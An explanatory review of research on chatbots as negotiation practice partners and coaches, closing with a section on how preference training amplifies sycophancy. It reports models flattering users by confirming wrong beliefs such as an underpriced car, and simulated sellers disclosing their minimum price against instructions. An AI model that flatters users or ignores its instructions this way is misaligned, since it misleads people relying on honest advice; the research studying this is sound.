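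The buyer got the lowest price the seller could accept, so the seller must have given way, although the paper interprets this flat pattern as a sign that the buyer was too compliant. Sellers based on several of the models also revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. A learner who practised buying from them would get used to paying the seller's minimum.

The researchers then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. A seller with a strong alternative and plenty of time should get a better price than one with neither. With o4-mini, the strong seller got a lower median price ($226,300) than the weak seller ($235,000). With GPT-4.1-nano, both got $235,000. The study had no human results for these variants, but a model that bargains without regard to its alternatives would be a poor partner for practising the use of a BATNA.

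Other experiments suggest that models make generous offers even when their results match people's. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player valued the other colours differently, at between 10 cents and $1, and knew only their own values. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both could gain if the first traded blue chips for the second's green ones. Players earned money according to their gains, so they had a reason to bargain well.

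GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a set of "Bayesian" agents then played the same games. The Bayesian agents are programs that estimate what each chip is worth to the other players, update the estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

In the version with three colours, people and GPT-4o achieved similar shares of the greatest possible total gain, 59% and 62%, but they traded differently. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered, while the language models often offered more than they asked for, in some cases five chips for one. The models also proposed more trades than people did that would have left the proposer worse off. Other models accepted most of these offers, which kept the group's total gain high. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they still achieved 74% to 80% of the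 possible gain across all versions of the game.

Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in one group, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person could have taken from a generous model. The players also couldn't talk. *Talking terms* examined bargaining between suppliers and retailers, and found that models again behaved much like people in a benchmark experiment but were more inclined to reach agreement.

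More recent models also agree very often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and 98.9% ended in agreement. They compared the results with game-theoretic predictions, not with human results, so the figure doesn't show that people would have agreed less often.

Opening offers affect models as well as people. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models worked out what the other side valued but often failed to use it to get better terms. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer's opening proposals were more strongly linked to the final terms than the seller's were. The pooled experiments described earlier found that ambitious openings work on people, so a learner who sees them succeed in practice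 is learning something that holds in real negotiations. Neither paper measured people on the same task, so they can't show whether models reward ambitious openings more than people do.

Some simulated negotiations end without agreement. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation, such as limits on trading by banks. They had up to 15 turns, and in each turn one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. An authority would decide anything left unsettled. Without structured notes, the agents failed to reach agreement in 314 of 315 negotiations.

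Some of these failures looked realistic. In one scenario, agents based on DeepSeek V3.2 softened their positions in 93% of the negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same path, but all 15 failed. GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, made only counterproposals. Simple programs that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 attempts, so the rules did allow it. When the models kept private notes on concessions and open issues, they agreed in 141 of 180 negotiations.

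Andric had no human groups for comparison, but cites research in which real negotiations over US regulations reached full consensus about a third of the time. The experiment also differs from haggling over a car, because the authority would step in and the parties had no prices to split. Still, after a small change to the instructions, the agents went from almost never agreeing to usually agreeing. A model that gives in too easily in one exercise may therefore never reach a deal in another.

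### Tougher personas and better training data

A designer who finds an opponent too soft can give it a tougher personality, and this does change the results. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 games in which a seller with costs of 40 units bargained with a buyer who would pay up to 60. They counted any price above 50 as a win for the seller. Sellers with a competitive persona won 65% of their games, compared with 33% for those with no persona and 15% for altruistic ones.

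It is less clear that the personas made the models more realistic. The average price was 59.5 when sellers won and 41.4 when buyers won. Most games therefore gave one side nearly everything, whereas the people bargaining over the house usually settled near the middle. The two games differ, and Jeon and colleagues used older models and no human players, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also found that buyers told to exaggerate their neediness won 61% of their games, compared with 48% for buyers with no persona, so the models playing sellers seem to have responded to the pleading.

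A persona may also affect an opponent's opening offer more than its decision to walk away. Nguyen and colleagues tested their freight-bargaining system against simulated truckers with different personalities. They ran each personality both as a language model with instructions and as a program that followed the rules exactly. The "hardliner" was supposed to start near the top of the range, concede very little and walk away in round 8. The language models opened about where they should, but as hardliners they conceded more and agreed more often than the programs did. The freight system's savings score was 0.658 against the language-model hardliners and 0.409 against the programmed ones.

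Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They propose setting a model's warmth and dominance on numerical scales, and they expect the model to keep its persona better than a person could, staying warm toward a hostile counterpart and firm against emotional appeals. The freight results give reason to doubt this, as does the earlier finding that warm messages led models to concede too much. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same persona may produce different behavior in different models.

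Making one behaviour more human can make others less so. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they found between simulators and people. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall score over 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one persona. The automatic revision in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* worked much better for style.

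The other remedy is to train the simulator on what real people wrote. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small AI assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people try them. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real users had sent to chatbots.

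Automated judges gave higher scores to the assistant that had practised with the role-player in those conversations, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the specially trained simulator 58.1% of the time. In automated tests, adding personas to the role-player helped but did not make it as effective as the trained simulator, and using a larger model as the role-player did not help.

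Such training doesn't always produce a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or behave more like people, and these scored between 46.9 and 67.2, well below the best general models. The researchers think these small models had trouble following complicated role instructions. None of this work involved bargaining. To train a realistic buyer, developers would need conversations with people who gave up as well as people who bought, but records of completed sales include only those who bought. Chen suggests training on the conversations of real non-buyers, or having a separate program track how willing the customer still is to buy. The second idea resembles the opponents described earlier in which a program sets the price.

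Qian and colleagues and *LLM Rationalis?* compared human bargainers with models from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and the leading ones of late 2026 may do better. But a stronger bargainer is not necessarily a more realistic one, so a school that wants a realistic opponent can't assume that the newest model will be one. Andric distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things that people would plausibly do. Most work on models aims to make them better solvers. Among the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, more capable models were reliably more human-like only within OpenAI's GPT series.

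### What a learner might wrongly conclude

User simulators and simple practice opponents are often both chat models instructed to play a customer, so both should be too polite, tend to volunteer information and be slow to end the conversation. The exact figures from customer-service tests should not carry over to negotiation. Some of the cooperation in those tests is realistic, because a customer who wants a refund has good reason to help the agent, but a car buyer has little reason to help the seller. An opponent with a fixed price limit and a rule for when to leave may also behave quite differently from an ordinary simulator.

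The claim that practising with an unrealistic opponent teaches people bad habits is also an inference, and the closest evidence comes from training software. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-player, and it improved with that partner but not with people. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, an agent that had also trained on conversations with the more varied customers completed 36.4% of its tasks with real people, against 29.5% for an agent trained only on the standard ones. Human learners differ from these systems because they have spent years dealing with other people. A student who has bought a car before may notice that the simulated seller gives in too quickly, but a beginner probably has less to compare it with.

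Sales pressure is the clearest example of what could go wrong. Suppose a learner selling the car tells each of 20 simulated buyers that it is a bargain and that they should take it today. If the buyers react as the simulated parents did to a pitch, 15 will seriously consider the purchase, compared with 9 of 20 real buyers who reacted like the real parents. The learner would overestimate how well the pitch works and get little practice in noticing that a customer is about to leave.

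Pressure does sometimes work on people. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which expressing anger won concessions, but only from people with poor alternatives. A good practice opponent would therefore give in to pressure when it has no good alternative and walk away when it has a better offer. Aggression can also fail against models. Walsh reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management that in a negotiation contest between AI agents, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to reach an impasse.

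Learners could draw other wrong conclusions from the behaviour that these studies found, though the evidence for some of them is much weaker.

| What happens in practice | What the learner may conclude | Evidence that models behave this way |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers stay interested after every sales pitch | Pressure rarely drives customers away | Chen's comparison with real customers of one company |
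| The price doesn't depend on either side's alternatives | A good BATNA isn't worth the effort of finding one | Small, older models bargaining with themselves in *LLM Rationalis?* |
| Pleading hardship brings the price down | Sellers respond to sympathy more than to reasons | Games between older models, run by Jeon and colleagues |
| Almost every negotiation ends in a deal | The other side will come round eventually | A comparison with people's results in *Talking terms* |

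A learner who has never seen a simulated buyer leave may become careless about preparing for an impasse. They may refuse a reasonable offer of $9,800 for a car because they expect a higher one, which a real buyer might not make.

Teachers can check for these problems without a large study. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people do a smaller set of the same tasks, both easy and hard. A business school that has results from years of classroom role-plays could run the same exercise with its practice opponent and compare the prices, the share of negotiations that end without a deal, and how often each side makes the first large concession. If a fifth of student pairs fail to agree but the model always reaches a deal, it agrees too easily, even if its messages sound human.

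## What coaching adds and whether practice improves bargaining

A learner who bargains better after an hour with a chatbot may have learned from the haggling, from the feedback afterwards, or just from doing the exercise twice. Researchers can separate these effects by giving some people practice alone and others practice with feedback. In the experiments that do this, practice alone helps little, and practice with specific feedback helps more. However, most of these experiments measure improvement by having learners bargain with another chatbot.

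### How ACE turns a transcript into feedback

In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) describe a bargaining coach they built at Columbia University. Recordings of 50 MBA students haggling in pairs over three different cars gave them 40 usable transcripts. With help from negotiation instructors, they then defined eight mistakes a buyer can make, two in preparing and six in the conversation. Two of the researchers labelled 288 turns to check the definitions and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

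The earlier used car example shows how the rules work. Suppose comparable cars sell for $9,200 to $10,800, and the buyer has a limit of $11,000 and a target of $9,700. The seller opens at $11,800. The buyer answers, "The mileage is high. I can do $8,800." The seller comes down to $11,000, the buyer goes up to $9,600, and they eventually settle at $10,300, which the buyer considers a bargain.

| What ACE checks | Rule | This buyer | Mistakes by MBA buyers |
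|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-away price | Equals the stated budget or, if there is none, is below the top market price | $11,000: mistake | 7 of 40 |
| Target | In the lowest third between the bottom market price and the buyer's limit | $9,700: fine | 15 of 40 |
| Small talk | The first turn is about something other than the deal | None: mistake | 28 of 40 |
| First offer | The buyer names a price first | The seller did: mistake | 15 of 40 |
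| Opening price | At most 90% of the target or, if the seller went first, low enough that the midpoint is no higher than the target | Midpoint of $10,300: mistake | 18 of 40 |
| Next three offers | Below the midpoint between the buyer's last offer and the seller's price (or the buyer's limit, if lower) | $9,600 is below $9,900: fine | 34 of 73 |
| Reasons | Each of the first four offers comes with a reason | Mileage, for the first: fine | 25 of 112 |
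| Closing | The buyer credits the other side's skill or recalls their own concessions, and doesn't celebrate | Celebrates: mistake | 36 of 40 |

The rule for opening prices is demanding. After the seller's $11,800, this buyer would have had to offer $7,600 or less to bring the midpoint down to $9,700. The rule for walk-away prices can be wrong. This buyer needs a car this week, and the only alternative costs $11,000, so $11,000 is the correct limit even though it is above the market range.

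A session with ACE has six steps:

1. The learner reads a scenario and writes down a target, a walk-away price and a planned opening.
2. The learner bargains with a GPT-4 bot until they agree on a price.
3. The program checks the learner's preparation against the formulas.
4. GPT-4 extracts the price from each of the learner's messages, and the program applies the formulas for offers. A related model, GPT-4o, judges the small talk, the reasons and the closing.
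5. For each mistake, GPT-4o explains what went wrong and why it matters, following examples that negotiation instructors wrote.
6. GPT-4o rewrites the learner's message without the mistake.

The $8,800 offer might become "I can do $7,600, because the mileage is high and it will soon need tyres." GPT-4o also comments on the learner's politeness and firmness, quoting their phrases.

A formula evaluates the offers, so a learner who is proud of the $8,800 opening gets the same assessment as one who regrets it. The language model's assessment of wording and tone is less constrained.

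### Two rounds against a bot

Shea and colleagues first tried ACE with about 100 people who bargained over the same used car twice. Those who got feedback improved more, but they might only have learned facts about that car. So the researchers wrote a second scenario for the main experiment, about the rent for a summer sublease. A trial with 46 people found no difference in difficulty between the two scenarios.

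In the main experiment, 374 people from an online research panel played the buyer in both scenarios. After the car negotiation, one group got ACE's feedback, another got none, and a third got general feedback from GPT-4, using a method that had improved language models' bargaining. All three groups answered reflection questions about the first round. No group got feedback on the second round.

| Group | People | Average car price | Average sublease price |
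|---|---|---|---|
| ACE's feedback | 119 | $12,891 | $7,528 |
| General GPT-4 feedback | 129 | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| No feedback | 126 | $12,948 | $7,827 |

The groups did about equally well on the car. On the sublease, the people ACE had coached paid $299 less than those without feedback, a saving of almost 4%, and $223 less than those with general feedback. Both differences were statistically significant, but general feedback alone made no significant difference. Someone who pastes a transcript into a chatbot and asks "How did I do?" gets something closer to the general feedback. Today's models may give better advice than GPT-4 did, but the result is a reason to give them specific rules to check.

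Participants' ratings of their own improvement barely reflected the difference, averaging 4.34 with ACE, 4.19 with general feedback and 4.17 with no feedback (p = 0.08, not significant). Learners' sense of their own progress is therefore weak evidence that a coach works.

### Practice with and without feedback

The ACE experiment had no group that skipped the first round, so it can't isolate the effect of practice. But the group without feedback did not improve significantly at bargaining between rounds. This is consistent with earlier research, cited by Shea and colleagues, which found that people don't learn negotiation tactics from experience alone.

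A trial at Stanford University suggests that practice alone can make people worse at a skill. The trial was in counselling, which calls for different skills from bargaining, but it compared practice alone with practice plus feedback. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors talk to simulated patients based on GPT-4o. Each had a 10-minute conversation with one patient, practised for 20 minutes with a second, then talked to a third for 10 minutes. During the practice, a random half could read feedback on their messages, including suggested rewordings. The feedback came from a smaller model that the researchers had trained on experts' comments.

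Automatic raters then measured how often the participants' messages showed each skill. Strong expressions of empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points in the group without feedback and rose by 5.4 points in the group with feedback, though that rise could be due to chance. The 15-point difference between the groups was large and statistically significant. Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), an account from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the feedback group as showing increased empathy. The trial better supports the more modest claim that feedback prevented a decline. The feedback group also asked better questions and reflected more of what patients told them, but the two groups' changes in these skills didn't differ significantly.

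Both groups cut back on unsuitable suggestions by nearly six points. Louie and colleagues attribute this to the simulated patients' sceptical responses to suggestions. But the patients reacted in much the same way to warm and cold messages, which Louie and colleagues say gave participants without feedback no reason to keep up the effort of being empathetic.

If this explanation is right, it applies to bargaining too. A simulated seller who lowers the price every round regardless of what the buyer says teaches buyers that they needn't give reasons. A coach could correct this by pointing out each offer the buyer made without giving a reason.

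Participants in the trial who practised without feedback also became overconfident. Their confidence in listening and questioning rose by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale. Before practising, they ranked their skills about 12 percentile points below their measured performance, and afterwards about 6 points above it. Across the trial, the weakest performers overrated themselves most.

*ConvoDojo*, from the Toyota Research Institute, is closer to the workplace. Cross, Santos and colleagues (2026) wanted an opponent that resists the learner for good reason, because chat models tend to agree. A language model plays the employee, and a separate program takes the conversation through four stages, from opening to resolution, changing the model's instructions at each one. A language model also scores the learner against a published method for difficult conversations, and the learner gets a report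 with the scores and rewritten messages.

The researchers tested it with 145 American managers. In the first conversation, each had to tell an employee to stop arriving late. One group only practised, another also got the report, and a third got the report and a page of advice beforehand. In the second conversation, about a conflict between two colleagues, everyone had the full system.

Confidence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Scores rose by 0.10, more than half a standard deviation, between the first and second conversations among the 113 managers whose scores the researchers could recover. In the second conversation, managers who had used the full system from the start scored 0.087 higher than those who had only practised (p = 0.03).

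The difference between the groups is better evidence than the overall rise in scores, because the second scenario may have been easier and some managers first saw the advice just before it. But the scoring model gave managers higher scores for following the method the advice described. The experiment therefore shows that they learned to follow the method, but not whether they got better at handling real employees.

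The built-in resistance was also too weak for many of the managers. When asked what to improve, they most often wanted more realism, including simulated employees who argued more. One manager described them as "more reasonable and thoughtful than those I sometimes deal with".

### Mistakes that a coach misses

A coach can be too generous by praising poor bargaining, which is a form of sycophancy, or by missing mistakes. When the coach misses a mistake, the learner can't easily tell its silence from approval. One way to detect both problems is to compare the coach's judgements with those of human experts.

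Shea and colleagues compared ACE with human labels on 26 conversations that they had not used to build it. ACE was right at least 90% of the time for every kind of conversational mistake, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most turns contain no mistake of a given kind. The MBA buyers made a closing mistake in nine conversations out of ten, which is about one turn in 20. A coach that never mentioned closing mistakes would therefore be right about 95% of the time, compared with 94% for ACE.

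Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of a detector's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds.

| Kind of mistake | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the first offer | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Weak opening price | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Weak later offer | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Offer without a reason | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Poor closing | 0.72 | 0.53 |

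ACE did best at detecting mistakes in the first offer and the opening price, and worst at detecting them in the learner's reasons and closings. For reasons and closings, its recall was lower than its precision, meaning it missed more mistakes than it wrongly flagged, so its errors mostly favoured the learner. This leniency came more from poor detection than from a tendency to please users.

The automatic raters that the Stanford researchers built for their trial were similarly better at finding strong empathy than empathy that needed improvement. Checked against human annotations, including those of three counselling experts, they scored 0.74 and 0.39 respectively on a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. For questions, the scores were 0.78 and 0.39. But the raters found poor suggestions more reliably than good ones. Rare events are harder to detect, which may explain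 some of the gap. The scores show that criticism is hard to automate, but not that learners got too much praise, because the raters measured the trial's results and did not write the feedback.

Both comparisons measure agreement with people, which can hide a bias. Suppose a coach and an expert grade the same 100 offers and disagree about 10. If the coach grades five of those too high and five too low, its average grade is about right. If it grades all ten too high, it agrees with the expert just as often but inflates the learner's results. A test for generosity therefore has to report the direction of the errors as well as their number.

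Learners' opinions can't replace such a test, because people may well give high ratings to feedback that is too kind. In the Stanford trial, 76% of participants found the AI feedback constructive and helpful, including people who saw it only after the experiment ended.

### A written handbook against two chatbots

Fear holds back many people preparing to ask for a raise as much as poor tactics do. For *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a coach called Trucey to help with both. Trucey asks about the user's situation and the boss's personality, gives advice in small pieces, and then plays the boss so the user can rehearse.

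The researchers randomly assigned 267 people to prepare with Trucey (134 people), ordinary ChatGPT (66) or a written handbook (67). The handbook contained the same negotiation theory as Trucey. Participants prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off, and answered the same questions before and after preparing.

| Change or rating | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
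| Sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Ease of use (out of 100) | 74.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

The handbook's clearest advantage was in empowerment, people's sense of competence and influence at work, where it beat Trucey by 0.40 standard deviations. It was also easier to use. Willingness to start a negotiation rose by similar amounts in all three groups, but the study had no group that did nothing, so the rise might only reflect having thought about the subject for half an hour.

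Trucey reduced fear the most, and Duddu and colleagues present this as a significant advantage over ChatGPT, but the evidence is weak. The difference from ChatGPT has a t-statistic of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference from the handbook was negligible. The study also measured fear with a single question on a five-point scale, and none of the participants went on to negotiate with anyone.

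Interviews with 15 other people help explain the handbook's success. Several wanted to see all the advice at once and skim it, especially when nervous, and found it tiring to get the same advice from a chatbot one message at a time. ChatGPT's replies averaged 363 words. Trucey's were shorter, averaging 136 words, but some users disliked getting advice in fragments.

Participants disagreed about rehearsing with a chatbot. Six rejected the idea, mostly because a chatbot can't reproduce the panic of a real conversation with a boss. Five liked it but found Trucey too agreeable and wanted a tougher simulated boss. One planned to read the handbook first and then practise with Trucey three or four times. That seems sensible, since the handbook is a faster way to get the information and Trucey can respond to the user, but the experiment had no group that used both.

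### Coaching salespeople on real calls

Sales companies can measure coaching by its results with customers. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments with sales agents at two financial technology companies. The AI coach analysed recordings of the agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback. It was older software that relied on speech analysis, and the agents practised on real customers instead of simulated ones.

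*Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a summary for the American Marketing Association, reports a first experiment in which 429 agents got either the AI coach or a human manager. The AI coach's advantage over the manager was greatest for middle-ranked agents. It was small for the weakest agents, who got more feedback than they could absorb, and for the strongest, who disliked taking advice from software.

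The second experiment cut the amount of feedback for 100 low-ranked agents, and their performance improved substantially. In the third, 451 agents from the top and bottom ranks got feedback from the AI coach, a manager, or a manager who passed on the AI coach's analysis. The last approach worked best for both ranks.

These results support the complaints about Trucey, since a coach's feedback can be correct but too much to use. A beginner who makes five of the eight mistakes ACE checks for may learn more from hearing about the worst one or two. The results also suggest that the software's feedback can help more when a teacher delivers it in person. They are weaker evidence on whether AI coaching is better than no coaching, because the first and third experiments compared it with human coaching.

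Some studies of simulated customers don't measure sales. Rodriguez and Boyer (2026), in *Applying Generative AI and Experiential Learning to the B2B Sales Process*, added generative AI to classroom sales role-plays and reported how valuable students thought it was. Students' opinions are useful for designing a course, but students can value a role-play without selling more afterwards.

### From a simulated seller to a real one

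The outcomes in these studies differ in how much they reveal about bargaining. The table goes from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Outcome | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More confidence | Managers who used ConvoDojo | In the trial by Louie and colleagues, confidence rose while empathy fell |
| Users say they like it or would use it | 90% of ConvoDojo's users would recommend it | People may like an exercise because it is easy |
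| Better deals against the same kind of bot | ACE's $299 saving on the sublease | The bot may reward tactics that fail with people |
| Better results with people | The sales agents studied by Luo and colleagues | They learned from real calls, without a simulated customer |

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a skill outside the setting where a person learned it. ACE's experiment shows some transfer, because the learners applied what they had learned from bargaining over a car to a sublease. ConvoDojo's managers also moved to a new scenario. Transfer to a different kind of opponent is harder, and there are particular reasons to doubt it here.

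GPT-4 dropped to its lowest price too quickly by default, so Shea and colleagues gave ACE's bot a higher temporary minimum price and lowered it to the true minimum after several turns. The coached learners also bargained for longer in the second round, so some of their saving may come from waiting for the bot's minimum to fall. Patience can work with people too, but a real car seller with a dealer's offer of $9,000 may stop answering messages.

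Learners bargained with the bot until they reached an agreement, so they could not lose the deal by taking a tough approach. The MBA students who bargained with one another over one of the three cars reached a deal in only 31% of conversations.

The risk of losing the deal can cancel out a better price. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay up to $11,000 for a car and would normally pay $10,300, a gain of $700. Tougher tactics learned from a bot bring the price down to $10,000, a gain of $1,000. If those tactics also cause three in ten real sellers to walk away, the average gain is 0.7 × $1,000, or $700 again. If four in ten walk away, the average gain falls to $600, which is less than the buyer would have gained without the training. In both cases, the tactics would look successful in an experiment that recorded only the prices of completed deals.

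ACE's coaching may also help because it teaches users to make the first offer and open ambitiously, which led to better prices in the experiments with people described in the first section. Those experiments found that ambitious openings lose some deals, and a bot that always agrees can't teach users about that risk. Setting a target before negotiating, or giving a reason with each offer, seems less likely to backfire.

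A direct test would train one group with the bot and coach, leave another untrained, and then have both bargain with people who don't know which group they are facing. It would count failure to reach a possible deal as no gain. None of the experiments with ACE, Trucey, ConvoDojo and the simulated patients did all of this. *Squat Rack*, a project from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, covers difficult conversations in general. Its users argue with a hostile voice agent and then review the conversation with a coaching agent. One of the project's stated aims is to find out whether the skills transfer to conversations with people.

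### Learning to bargain and getting help with a deal

A model's help during a negotiation can change the result without teaching the person to negotiate alone, which is the purpose of practice. For example, a buyer who asks a model for comparable prices and an opening offer, then copies its messages into the chat with the seller, might get a good price but be no better prepared for the next purchase.

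Help can even hinder learning. Louie and colleagues cite studies in which suggestions during a conversation distracted learners and made them dependent, and in which some learners did worse once the help stopped. Their own system commented on a message only after the counsellor had sent it, as a human supervisor would, to leave the counsellor in control of the conversation and help them reflect afterwards. A bargaining coach that supplies the next counteroffer could make learners dependent too. Waiting until learners have made their own counteroffer gives them an attempt to correct.

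Comparing people who use AI help with people who don't is also an unreliable way to judge whether it works. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations among several people who could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that bargained for them. Where a delegate was available, people who declined it did slightly better than people in games without AI, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The paper warns that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to decline. Surveys in which car shoppers who use AI report feeling better prepared have the same problem, because these may be the shoppers who prepare most anyway.

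Random assignment avoids this problem. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, gave randomly chosen sales and support staff at a large technology company a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls live. Its planned measures include how often staff win a sale and what they go on to learn, so it could show whether sales success and learning rise together.

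Someone who buys a car every ten years may reasonably prefer to ask a model for help with each purchase rather than train to become a good negotiator.

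## Why training on user approval makes models agreeable

A buyer who asks a model for help with each purchase depends on it to flag a hoped-for price that is wrong. Developers train chat models partly by asking people which of two answers is better, and people sometimes choose the one that agrees with them. Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree with users.

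### From paired answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's judgements. This last stage, preference training, has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A paid rater or a user picks the better one. Some developers have another model do part of this work.
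3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It gives each answer a score, r, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to choose.
4. The developer adjusts the chat model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

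P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. If A scores one point more, it wins about 73% of the time.

The fourth step maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the original model. The distance is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers, and a small β makes it cheap to move away. At the best balance, nothing more is gained by shifting probability from one answer to another. This happens when r − β ln(new/old) is the same for every answer, which means that

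new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(r/β)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training. Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

### How a 60% lean becomes an 87% habit

A buyer looking at the used car with a market value of $10,000 writes, "I'm thinking this is a $9,000 car, does that sound right?" The model can flatter the buyer by confirming $9,000, or answer honestly that comparable cars sell for about $10,000. Suppose it gives the flattering answer 10% of the time before preference training, and raters who see both answers choose the flattering one 60% of the time.

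Under the choice rule, the flattering answer's score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A 10% share means odds of 1 to 9, which training raises to about 6.4 to 1. The model now flatters the buyer about 87% of the time.

| Share of raters who choose flattery | Model's flattery rate after training (10% before, β = 0.1) |
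|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 51% | 14% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 87% |

The same process nearly eliminates flattery if raters lean slightly against it. With weaker training (β = 1), the 60% lean toward flattery would raise its rate only from 10% to 14%.

The starting rate also matters. A model that flattered the buyer 0.1% of the time before training would reach only about 5% afterward. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little to amplify when a model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. Models can rarely be that sure of a used car's price, so training can probably amplify flattery more in price estimates than in answers about well-known facts.

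The example has only one honest answer, but in real training a model can write many, and some are much better than others. Suppose nine honest answers are curt corrections and a tenth lists recent sales. Raters choose the flattering answer over each curt correction 60% of the time, but over the sales list only 1% of the time. They choose flattery in 54% of all these comparisons, yet training would favour the answer with the sales list because its score is far above the rest. The reverse can happen too, if a few flattering answers score exceptionally well.

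The formula also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It treats each question separately, although what a model learns from one kind of question can affect its answers to others. Developers also combine several reward signals, so raters' approval is only part of what they optimise.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that raters favour agreement. They studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on which answers people preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than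 about six percentage points.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Still, the results suggest that a price adviser's correction should include reasons, such as comparable sales.

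Later work found a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human choices. Sharma and colleagues used the HH-RLHF set.

| Set of human choices | Chosen answer more agreeable | No difference | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
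|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of these shares are close to the 60% in the car example, but they include many cases in which agreement was correct because the user was right. The preference for agreement was often strongest in those cases. When the user made an invalid moral or personal claim, the win rate of more agreeable answers was 23.4 percentage points higher than their loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but slightly lower than their loss rate in Community Alignment.

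Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly think these results weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But a model might still learn from many correct users that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't train a model on the data.

Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correcting replies scored higher on most of them. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and more truthful on the others, which matches the theory.

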